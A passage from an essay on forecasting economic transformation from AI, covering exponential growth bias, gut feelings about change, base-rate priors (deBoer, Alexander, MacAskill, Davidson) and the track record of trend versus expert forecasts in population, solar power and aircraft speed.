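| 2 | 320 hours | about 11 hours |
| 3 | 2,560 hours | about 17 hours |

Someone who misjudged the trend this badly could accept it completely and still see no transformation coming.

Showing people more of the series didn't help, as the title of the follow-up indicates. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found a considerably smaller bias when the series shrank instead of growing, though even with numerical series only about a quarter of participants reached the statistical standard.

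In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of known Covid-19 cases on each of five days in March 2020. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

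In two further experiments, Lammers and colleagues reduced the bias by taking people through the arithmetic step by step. These people also supported social distancing more. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes these experiments and repeats the design with politics students, whom its authors expected to be less prone to the bias.

How a trend is plotted also affects how well people extend it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment in which 122 people each extended 20 graphs of an epidemic. Their underestimates were largest on an ordinary scale when the epidemic was well advanced, and they came close to the right answer on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested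 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. Logarithmic scales helped in this experiment too, as did knowing more mathematics.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate. METR reports its trend as a doubling time, so its readers should be less prone to the bias than people who see only a percentage. They could still have it, since Lammers and colleagues told their participants the doubling time and the participants still showed it.

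People don't notice that they misjudge exponential growth. In an experiment that paid for correct answers, *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that participants greatly overestimated their own accuracy. A calculator can prevent arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help someone who misunderstands how the growth works.

### What the experiments leave open about society

In most of these experiments, the right answer was the value on an exponential curve. But Schonger and Sele acknowledge that an S-shaped curve may be a better model in the long run, so people who guess low may be using a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory. When the exponential would have reached 1,000, the logistic curve described earlier, with its ceiling of 100, is at 91, so the correct guess would be less than a tenth of the exponential value.

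People can also doubt social change without misjudging a curve. When Karger and colleagues told economists to assume rapid progress in AI, the economists' median growth forecast was still only 3.5%. Exponential growth bias can't explain that forecast, because the economists had no performance curve to misjudge, though the bias could explain why someone thinks machines will never reach the abilities in the scenario.

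The bias does affect how people imagine ordinary growth. In *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses a study that asked people to estimate the total effect of economic growth over many years. About 90% of participants guessed below the correct answer, a rise of 238.64%, which is what 5% a year produces in 25 years. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate to find the doubling time, so an economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 29 years. A person who expects little to change is therefore probably underestimating the growth that even the commonsense forecast implies.

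When people misjudge how quickly attitudes have changed, they most often overestimate the change. Mastroianni and Dana asked people how American opinion on various issues had shifted over several decades. According to *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, the average guess was biased on 98% of the questions, and on 57% people thought opinion had changed more than it had. They sometimes got the direction wrong too. For example, participants thought Americans increasingly wanted to limit immigration, when attitudes had moved the other way (Mastroianni, 2022).

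Opinions are only one part of society, and these people were recalling the past rather than predicting the future. Still, the results make it hard to defend a general rule that people underestimate change. To correct a feeling about the pace of change, a forecaster needs to know whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate, and that seems to depend on whether the person is extending a steep curve or judging a society.

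### When the gut lags behind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted the argument that advanced AI might be catastrophic, and worked on it professionally, but it didn't feel real to him. He could picture a nuclear war, but when he asked a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine an AI killing everyone, the colleague answered "whirling knives". Carlsmith writes that he still expected normality at a gut level. At the time he took this as a sign that he should perhaps be more sceptical of the argument. By 2023 he gave his gut feeling less weight, partly because of how gut feelings behave in other cases.

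One of his examples is young men who set off for war. If asked, they might have said that the trenches would be horrible and that friends would die, but surrounded by flags and smiling relatives, they didn't feel it until they arrived. Similarly, everybody knows they will die, yet a doctor's estimate in months still comes as a revelation. People's gut feeling that they won't die carries no special information about how long they will live.

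Carlsmith's third example is large language models. He had followed the research and expected the models to improve quickly, but when he first used one of the new generation, part of him was still surprised. He realised that he had never pictured simply talking to a clever machine, even though he had talked to Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

Carlsmith calls the lesson "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he credits to Trevor Levin. Ordinary surprise means that events have contradicted what a person believed. In these cases, events match the person's explicit beliefs but still feel surprising, so their gut feeling probably left out information they already had. To check, they can ask what probability they would have given the event a month earlier. Carlsmith did this after reading a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. The paper made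 him feel more strongly that our own world might be a simulation, but a friend had predicted such things months before, and Carlsmith hadn't doubted the prediction.

That check reveals an inconsistency, but not whether the gut feeling should have changed earlier or shouldn't have changed when it did. Carlsmith gives an example of the second case. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance.

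War and death are also easy to accept intellectually, because nobody seriously doubts that soldiers suffer or that people die, whereas a forecast of economic upheaval depends on an argument that may be wrong. Carlsmith's examples show that feeling calm is weak evidence against such a forecast, but they don't make the forecast more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of people would feel calm years before a transformation and 99% would feel calm if none were coming. Feeling calm would then lower a 20% estimate only to about 19%. The language model example is more relevant, since his explicit forecast proved better than his gut feeling, but it concerned what machines could do, which he could test by typing to one.

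He still treats gut feelings as a signal. If someone claims to believe something but doesn't feel or act as if it were true, he thinks they should ask why. He also warns that people who urge others to ignore their guts are sometimes trying to get past a useful defence. He generally trusts the feelings he will have later, whether he is more or less afraid by then, because he will have seen more. But people quickly get used to new things, he adds, so a machine that would once have seemed frightening can feel ordinary because the rest of its owner's life hasn't changed.

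### Alarm can be borrowed too

People can pick up a gut feeling of alarm from a frightening story or a group of worried friends, just as they pick up a sense of normality from daily life. Carlsmith acknowledges the suspicion that people who fear AI are simply fearful, and writes that if the danger is a fantasy, it is probably connected with their own flaws.

Kahneman and Klein point out that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Someone who hears the same forecast from ten friends may feel they have ten reasons to believe it, even though all ten read the same essay. People also unknowingly replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked how likely an upheaval is, they may report how vividly they can picture it. This would make a sceptic who can't picture it too calm, and a reader of detailed scenarios too worried.

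Hearing a number can have a similar effect. If researchers first ask people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people give much higher estimates of the price than if they first ask about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000, yet people confidently deny that the first number influenced them. A forecaster whose friends or colleagues all talk about the same year, whether 2030 or 2060, has probably been influenced in the same way.

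Feelings picked up from other people carry less information because they would be there whether or not a transformation was coming. Suppose, extending the invented example, that 5% of people feel alarmed if a transformation is coming and 1% if it isn't. Alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises a 20% estimate of the chance of a transformation to 56%. Now suppose one of these people joins an anxious group whose members feel alarmed 45% of the time if a transformation is coming and 41% if it isn't. Equally strong alarm would then raise the 20% estimate only to about 22%.

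### Telling an informed feeling from a failure of imagination

How much a feeling about the pace of change tells a forecaster depends partly on the experience that produced it. Someone who has watched thirty hospitals buy software has direct experience to draw on, whereas reading thirty essays about hospitals mainly teaches a person what the essayists think. The experience also has to include cases that could have turned out differently. Someone who has lived only through decades of steady growth, for example, has had no chance to learn what the beginning of a transformation feels like.

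A feeling is also more informative if it comes with a mechanism. Others can check a claim like "Hospitals won't adopt this quickly because they remain liable for its mistakes", which would lose force if the law changed, but they can't check "It just won't happen". Still, some people have good hunches they can't explain, as the nurses did, so a forecaster shouldn't immediately dismiss an unexplained one. The researchers learned more by asking the nurses about specific babies than by asking for a theory, and a forecaster could similarly ask a sceptic which past technology this one reminds them of.

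Klein's "premortem" is another way to draw out a mechanism. Members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and take two minutes to write down why. A sceptic could imagine that the economy of 2036 is unrecognisable and explain how it happened, while an extrapolator could imagine that it looks much the same and explain why. The sceptic's disbelief may come from a lack of imagination if they can't think of any route to that unrecognisable economy, but probably doesn't if they can describe several and say what would block each one.

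The last check is whether the same feeling would have been right in earlier cases, including both changes that came quickly and predicted changes that never came. A person who always expects things to stay the same would have been right in 2016 that radiologists would keep their jobs, but wrong in early 2020 that office workers would keep commuting. A person who always expects upheaval would have been wrong about the radiologists and right about the commuters, so neither feeling helps to tell the two kinds of case apart.

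Memory is unreliable for this purpose, because people tend to forget how little they imagined beforehand. Kucharski therefore suggests writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens. A forecaster could do this with changes that take a few months, such as whether their workplace will adopt a new tool by the summer, and would have a useful record within a few years. But people who are skilled at some judgments in a field are often unskilled at others, so a good record over months would be only weak evidence of skill over decades.

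## How improbable is a transformation to begin with?

The 5% prior in the earlier examples was only an illustration. Forecasters who can't trust their intuition about the pace of change need another way to choose a prior, and they usually start from how often transformations have happened. The result depends heavily on whether they measure that frequency per year, per person, per unit of economic progress or per attempt.

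### One lifetime in 300,000 years

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that commentators, especially on AI, should assume they don't live at a special time, just as the Copernican principle in cosmology holds that humans don't occupy a special place in the universe. He compares a long human life of 100 years with a span of 300,000 years for our species, including 50,000 still to come. He puts that lifetime's share at 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, which makes his argument look ten times stronger. He concludes that anyone who thinks they live in an especially important period needs extraordinary evidence, particularly because people like to believe that their own times matter.

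Scott Alexander, whom deBoer criticizes, corrects the figure in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* and then rejects the method. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a missile attack. Nobody thinks a nuclear crisis was just as likely in 184,500 BC, but if every year counted equally, it would be an astonishing coincidence that this one fell within deBoer's lifetime.

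Alexander instead asks what an event depends on, an approach loosely based on an argument by Toby Ord. Asteroids strike regardless of what people are doing, so years are the right thing to count. The greatest playwright in history could be any of the people who have ever lived, about 7% of whom are alive now. A major invention depends on technical and economic progress, so Alexander estimates how much of all such progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

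World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion in that time, so two thirds of all growth in absolute terms is recent. Alexander thinks proportional growth matters more. Farming may have raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, while a new tractor might raise one from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds more bushels, but it isn't the more important invention. On a proportional scale, deBoer's lifetime contains about 20% of all progress measured by output and 15% measured by productivity. Alexander uses 15%, then doubles it because there have been two changes this large, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

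| Unit of counting | Share that falls in one lifetime | Expected transformations per lifetime, given two so far |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.033% | 0.0007 |
| People | 7% | 0.14 |
| Proportional economic progress | 15% | 0.3 |

Alexander therefore starts with a chance of about 30% that a person will see a third such change. He admits that he ignores details that could change the result two- or threefold, such as the difference between a whole lifetime and the part already lived. If the 30% covers the forty-odd years deBoer had lived, the chance in any ten years is about 8%.

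The rate is estimated from only two events, so the usual 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the estimate to more than three and a half times it. The ten-year figure could therefore be anything from 1% to about 25%. Alexander also assumes that transformations become more likely in proportion to economic progress, which is plausible but hard to check with two cases.

DeBoer disputes that progress is unusually fast now. He thinks growth has slowed sharply since about 1970, and electrification, sanitation and the germ theory of disease did far more for people than the iPhone. Alexander's productivity figure already allows for the slowdown, which is why he uses 15% instead of 20%. This adjustment lowers his estimate by a quarter, whereas measuring by progress instead of years had multiplied it by 450.

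The comparison with Copernicus has another problem. Astronomers can call a galaxy typical because matter is spread evenly across very large distances, which gives them an average to compare it with. Ćirković and Balbi (2019) point out in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* that time has no such average. All the ordinary matter in a young galaxy is gas, but the share falls towards zero as stars form, and it's unclear which era would have the typical value. They conclude that typicality in time can be defined only within a stated limit, such as the lifetime of the Sun. They add that this doesn't make the present special. DeBoer therefore has no typical century to compare ours with, but people who expect a transformation don't gain an alternative baseline either.

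DeBoer's remark about vanity still holds, but it concerns the evidence more than the prior. If people in every age find reasons to think their own time is decisive, then finding such reasons today is weak evidence. Strong evidence can still overturn a low prior. Alexander notes that few people are born in Los Angeles, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should conclude that they were born there.

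### The most influential people who will ever live

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) directs a more careful version of deBoer's argument at a bolder claim, that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomically large number who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it.

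Suppose a trillion trillion people are still to come and you are equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is still one in 100 million.

People are right to believe many things that had tiny prior probabilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but a dealer who sees that order should believe it. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill is similarly suspicious of arguments that we live at the most influential time ever, because he thinks faulty reasoning would explain that conclusion better than its being true. To show how easily people overrate the importance of their own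 time, he quotes Li Si, a statesman in ancient China who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill puts numbers on this suspicion in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 post that preceded the chapter. He supposes that people at the most influential time would certainly see evidence of it, and that people at other times would have a 1% chance of seeing evidence that looked just as good. The likelihood ratio of 100 raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. He thinks 1% is cautious, since early Christians, Protestant reformers and people who lived through the world wars could all have thought their times decisive. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, and he called it very unstable.

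Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that people who call this century decisive usually do so because humanity might not survive it. They can't take trillions of descendants for granted. Imagine a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that it is the first of a million. The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, so it is tempting to give this one a 1 in 900,000 chance of being the most influential of those remaining. But the right method is to work out the chance in each case and average the results:

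10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000,000 = just over 10%

If *N* is the unknown number of people or centuries, the prior is the expected value of 1/*N*, which can be far greater than 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance that the present generation is the last raises MacAskill's prior by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

MacAskill had already corrected the way his post stated the prior. He maintains that the claim worth discussing is that this is the most influential time and that an enormous future will follow it. The prior for both being true remains tiny, so the two philosophers are largely assessing different propositions.

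MacAskill thinks the best argument on the other side is that growth is unusually fast. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. Spreading that 10% evenly over the 100 centuries gives our century 0.1%, and MacAskill thinks the argument gives little reason to favour this century over the next few dozen.

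Only part of this carries over to forecasts of transformation. The industrial revolution transformed the economy without necessarily making the people who lived through it the most influential in history. Someone who predicts a third transformation doesn't have to think it will be the last or the greatest, so they can start from a prior like Alexander's. MacAskill's tiny prior applies in full only to stronger predictions, such as the one he attributes to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a superintelligent machine will determine the whole future of civilisation.

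His suspicion of our reasoning applies to both kinds of prediction, but it weakens the case much less when the prior is higher. A likelihood ratio of 100 would raise a 5% prior to 84%. If one century in ten produced equally impressive false evidence, the ratio would be 10, which would raise the same prior to 34%. A ten-year forecast therefore depends more on how often people have wrongly expected a transformation than on how many people will ever live.

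### Strange futures on both sides

DeBoer places the burden of proof on whoever calls the present unusual. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky answers that every view of humanity's long-run future implies that the present is unusual. He finds it almost impossible to imagine economic growth continuing at its current rate for more than another 8,200 years, so growth must eventually speed up, slow down or stop. (After 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year, the economy would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size.)

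If growth slows for good, people today are living near the end of the fastest growth there will ever be, and if it speeds up, the future will be stranger still. Karnofsky similarly argues that if humans or their machines eventually spread across the galaxy, even 100,000 years from now, we are among its earliest intelligent inhabitants. He also finds it odd to rule this out forever so soon after people built the first computers and spacecraft. He thinks we are on a "rocket ship that took off five seconds ago", so people who forecast a transformation are not predicting the end of a long period of normality.

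Karnofsky's argument about the long run is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a transformation merely because it would make our time special. A sceptic who thinks growth will gradually fade also has to defend that claim. But if the present pattern were equally likely to end in any of the 820 decades in 8,200 years, the chance of it ending in the next one would be about 0.12%, and some of those endings would be slowdowns rather than transformations. A person can accept the whole argument and still expect growth of 2.5% in 2036, so someone who predicts a transformation by then needs evidence specifically about the next ten years.

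### Two trends that pull apart

Lindy's law seems to offer evidence that a transformation is improbable. If rich economies have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, the law implies only about a 6% chance that this pattern will end in the next ten years. The chance of a transformation should be lower still, since the pattern could also end in stagnation.

But the same rule gives the AI trend a 41% chance of lasting those ten years too. Since 94% and 41% add up to 135%, there must be at least a 35% chance that both ordinary growth and the AI trend last. So if AI keeps improving at its present rate for ten years, the chance that growth stays ordinary must be at least 85% (35/41).

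Many sceptics would accept that figure because they think institutions will adopt AI slowly, but an extrapolator wouldn't. If an extrapolator thinks ten more years of such progress would bring an 80% chance of transformation, then a 41% chance of that progress implies at least a 33% chance of transformation, not 6%. The extrapolator therefore has to reject one of the two applications of the rule. They might say the age of the growth pattern is a poor guide because people did nearly all the work throughout those 150 years. A sceptic might say seven years is too short a record, or that the inputs behind the progress are running out.

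A forecaster who expects past trends to continue also has to choose how far back to start. Karnofsky points out that people are used to constant growth, but that growth accelerated over much of history. Long records of population show the same pattern. On that scale, the constant growth of the last 150 years is the exception.

### Seventy years without success

A forecaster can also consider how much effort has gone into a technology without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) estimated when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when most people say AI research began. Each year this person learned how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet succeeded.

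He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Let each year have the same unknown chance of success, and treat every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). After 70 years without success, the chance of failing for another ten is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

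The chance of success within those ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. Lindy's law gives almost the same answer, since a 70-year run of failure has a 70/80 chance of lasting ten more years.

Davidson found two serious faults in the rule. It gave researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, although ambitious projects almost never succeed so quickly. The result also depended on an arbitrary choice of time unit, because counting each month rather than each year as an attempt would have raised the 91% to 99%.

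His remedy was to choose a sensible chance for the first year by looking at other technologies. In the simplest version, a first-year chance of 1/*X* falls to 1/(*X* + *n*) after *n* failures. The chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* ÷ (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten years after 70 failures |
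|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should sharply lower the expectations of someone who thought success would be immediate, but barely change those of someone who thought the work would take centuries. This is why Davidson did not regard the failure so far as strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. To reach a much lower probability, a forecaster had to assume from the start that the problem was extremely hard.

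He favoured a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. One of his comparisons was with 11 ambitious achievements in science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years. A list of completed projects makes such work look easier than it is, because it leaves out projects that failed. He also considered how rarely technologies transform work and society. He thought all these comparisons were fairly weak, and that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

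He then replaced years with other measures of effort. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two figures are higher because he expected both inputs to grow quickly, so each year would include more attempts. After combining the methods and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he forecast in 2021 an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

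These figures are a historical forecast, which Davidson meant as a prior to update with other evidence. His isolated observer didn't know what AI systems could do or how quickly they were improving. Using the 8% today without considering what AI has since become able to do would ignore the evidence he set aside. AGI also differs from a transformation, which could come long after AGI or, with less general systems, before it.

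A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong post explaining the model, calls the model useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" is, let alone give it a probability. The objection is fair if one takes the trials literally, but a first-year chance of 1/300 can also be read as an even chance of success within 299 years, which people can discuss without imagining any trials. Davidson likewise argued that his results came from his inputs and would change little under a different model.

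Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, suggests counting the people interested in the question rather than counting years. If their number grows exponentially, about half of them live in the last doubling period before AGI arrives, which makes an early date more likely. Alexander's reply to deBoer makes the same change from years to people, with the same effect.

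### Choosing what to count

Any event belongs to many reference classes, and each may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The table converts the earlier counts into starting probabilities for the next ten years.

| Reference class | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| Years of human existence (two transformations in 300,000) | 0.007% |
| Years since farming began (two in about 12,000) | 0.2% |
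| Years of AI research, using Davidson's 1/300 | 2.6%, for AGI |
| Long spells of steady growth, using Lindy's law | 6%, including slowdowns |
| Proportional economic progress, using Alexander's 30% | 8% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that each side can pick the reference class that suits it. Kokotajlo's criticism of the term "outside view" also applies. Using the term for the first row of the table gives that row a reputation that comes from much closer comparisons than one between the present and the Stone Age.

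Defenders of base rates can answer that some reference classes are plainly better than others. The first row gives a century without writing or engineers the same weight as the twentieth, which nobody would do on any other question about technology. Davidson takes several classes, derives a rough figure from each, and weights them by relevance. The last three rows all use some knowledge of modern economies or modern research, and their figures fall between 2.6% and 8%. They measure different things and rest on little data, so their agreement is only weak evidence. But a forecaster who starts at 0.01% should explain why they ignore all three, and one who starts at 50% has probably included some of the evidence about AI in their prior and may later count it twice.

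People's choice of reference class often reflects what they already believe about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't, disagree less about the technology than about how technology develops over the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, share much of their data, but Kurzweil sees a series of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that together form an exponential, while Modis sees the middle of a single large S-curve.

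In Fisher and Severini's simplified account, progress accelerates if innovations come faster than new bottlenecks, stagnates if they come more slowly, and stays steady if the two keep pace. They cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, a society has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep producing ideas at a constant rate. A forecast of steady growth therefore also requires strong assumptions, particularly if populations stop growing.

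Fisher and Severini nevertheless place a heavy burden of proof on transformationalists, who they say must show that machines can be intelligent, that long-run historical patterns will hold, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. That seems right for those who call a transformation inevitable. Someone who gives it a 10% chance needs to show much less, because a 50% chance of each condition would be enough if the three were independent. The sceptic's forecast also depends on certain conditions, including that research effort keeps growing and that machines don't suddenly supply far more of it.

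Fisher and Severini doubt that science can settle these questions, but readings of history do sometimes produce predictions that fail. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted it would level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

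## The record of trends and expert judgement in other technologies

In November 1960, about fifty years after Henry Adams drew his line to infinity, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published another curve that reached infinity in the 2020s. They forecast in the journal *Science* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Enough time has passed to score their forecast and later ones about solar power, aircraft and an epidemic.

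### The doomsday equation

The three researchers fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The fitted final date had a margin of 5.5 years on either side, so the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was presumably a joke.

Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve by supposing that a larger human population might develop better technology and grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger. If the growth rate is roughly proportional to the population, each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into the years before 2026, whereas an exponential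 never reaches infinity.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% |

For 1 October 2026, the formula gives about 1.4 trillion people, roughly 170 times the real number.

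For decades, though, the forecast looked good. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that population was still ahead of the equation's curve in 1994, halfway to the final date. A sceptic who dismissed the equation in 1960 would have seen more than thirty years of data that supported von Foerster's forecast.

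The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Exponential growth at a constant 1.9% or so a year from 1960 would have produced the same total in 1994, so the data hardly favoured a rising growth rate over a constant one. The growth rate itself was a better test. It had been falling since the 1960s, although the total kept matching the formula for years afterwards. In 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8%.

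*End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, blames the model for leaving out finite resources. The equation does leave them out, but population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they went hungry. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s and about 2.3 by 2020. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that a stable population would require families of just above two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult to arrange, but parents in most countries came close to that number without anyone arranging it.

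People in 1960 could have known that the curve would stop fitting without foreseeing smaller families. Few populations have ever had much more than 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so even if nobody died, growth could hardly exceed 5% a year. The formula's growth rate passes 5% in 2007. The three researchers reassured their readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is correct in calendar years, but over those years the curve rises from 2.8 billion people to infinity.

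### Solar power and the forecasts that flattened too early

Forecasters who expected solar installations to level off were wrong. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations. Edition after edition projected that yearly installations would level off or fall slightly, but they kept growing. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) calculate that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. At that rate, it doubles in less than two years and grows about 56,000-fold in thirty.

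Cost forecasts were just as cautious. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams produced them with integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and climate together.

| | Fall in cost per year | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
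| Most optimistic projection | under 6% | over 54% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

The average projected cost was nearly four times too high after ten years. Modellers call such figures projections, not forecasts, because they depend on assumed policies. But according to Way and colleagues, projected costs were consistently too high even in scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies.

Most of these teams had started from a sound method, Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The modellers then added limits that seemed sensible, such as a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum speed of installation, because a model without limits may project panels being installed faster than anyone could build them. But real costs repeatedly fell below the assumed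 minimums, and every added limit pushed the projected costs up. A forecast published in 2010 that applied Wright's law without these limits came much closer to the actual cost in 2020.

Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon compared expert and statistical forecasts of energy technology costs in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a best guess and a range of likely costs. The statistical forecasts came from four methods that project costs from either time or cumulative production, using only the data available when each forecast began. The researchers checked both kinds of forecast against costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear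 electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water.

The statistical models did better than the experts. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods' central forecasts were too high in five cases out of six. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports the researchers' warning that six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that models beat experts in general, particularly when new climate policies were pushing down several of the costs at once.

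Experts have made similar errors elsewhere in energy. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric lorries, which together implied that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what a similar survey had predicted five years earlier.

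Fear of embarrassment may explain some of this caution. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost in ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. In this case, the absurdity heuristic affects people who know the data.

Experts are sometimes too optimistic about a technology, as they were about nuclear power. For several decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Extrapolating its growth would also have produced poor forecasts, because nuclear power spread about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind have recently, and then levelled off.

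### The airspeed record

Aircraft offer a clearer example of a trend that stopped. A German propeller plane reached 755 km/h in 1939, and an American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record of about 3,530 km/h in 1976. The record had therefore doubled about every 17 years. Another three doublings would have brought it to about 28,000 km/h by 2026, fast enough to orbit the Earth, but the 1976 record still stands.

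*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two causes, the engine's limit and the lack of anyone willing to pay for a better one. The second seems to have mattered more, because a faster engine already existed. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane, flew at about 7,270 km/h, though this doesn't count towards the record because a bomber carried it into the air. By the 1970s, armed forces could photograph distant countries from satellites and strike them with missiles, so they had little use for a plane twice as fast as the SR-71.

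Lindy's law would not have helped a forecaster in 1976. The record had been rising for about seventy years, so the rule implied a 58% chance that it would keep rising for another fifty. A forecaster could have done better by asking who would buy the next generation of aircraft, though answering that might have required some knowledge of both engineering and economics.

### The first months of Covid-19

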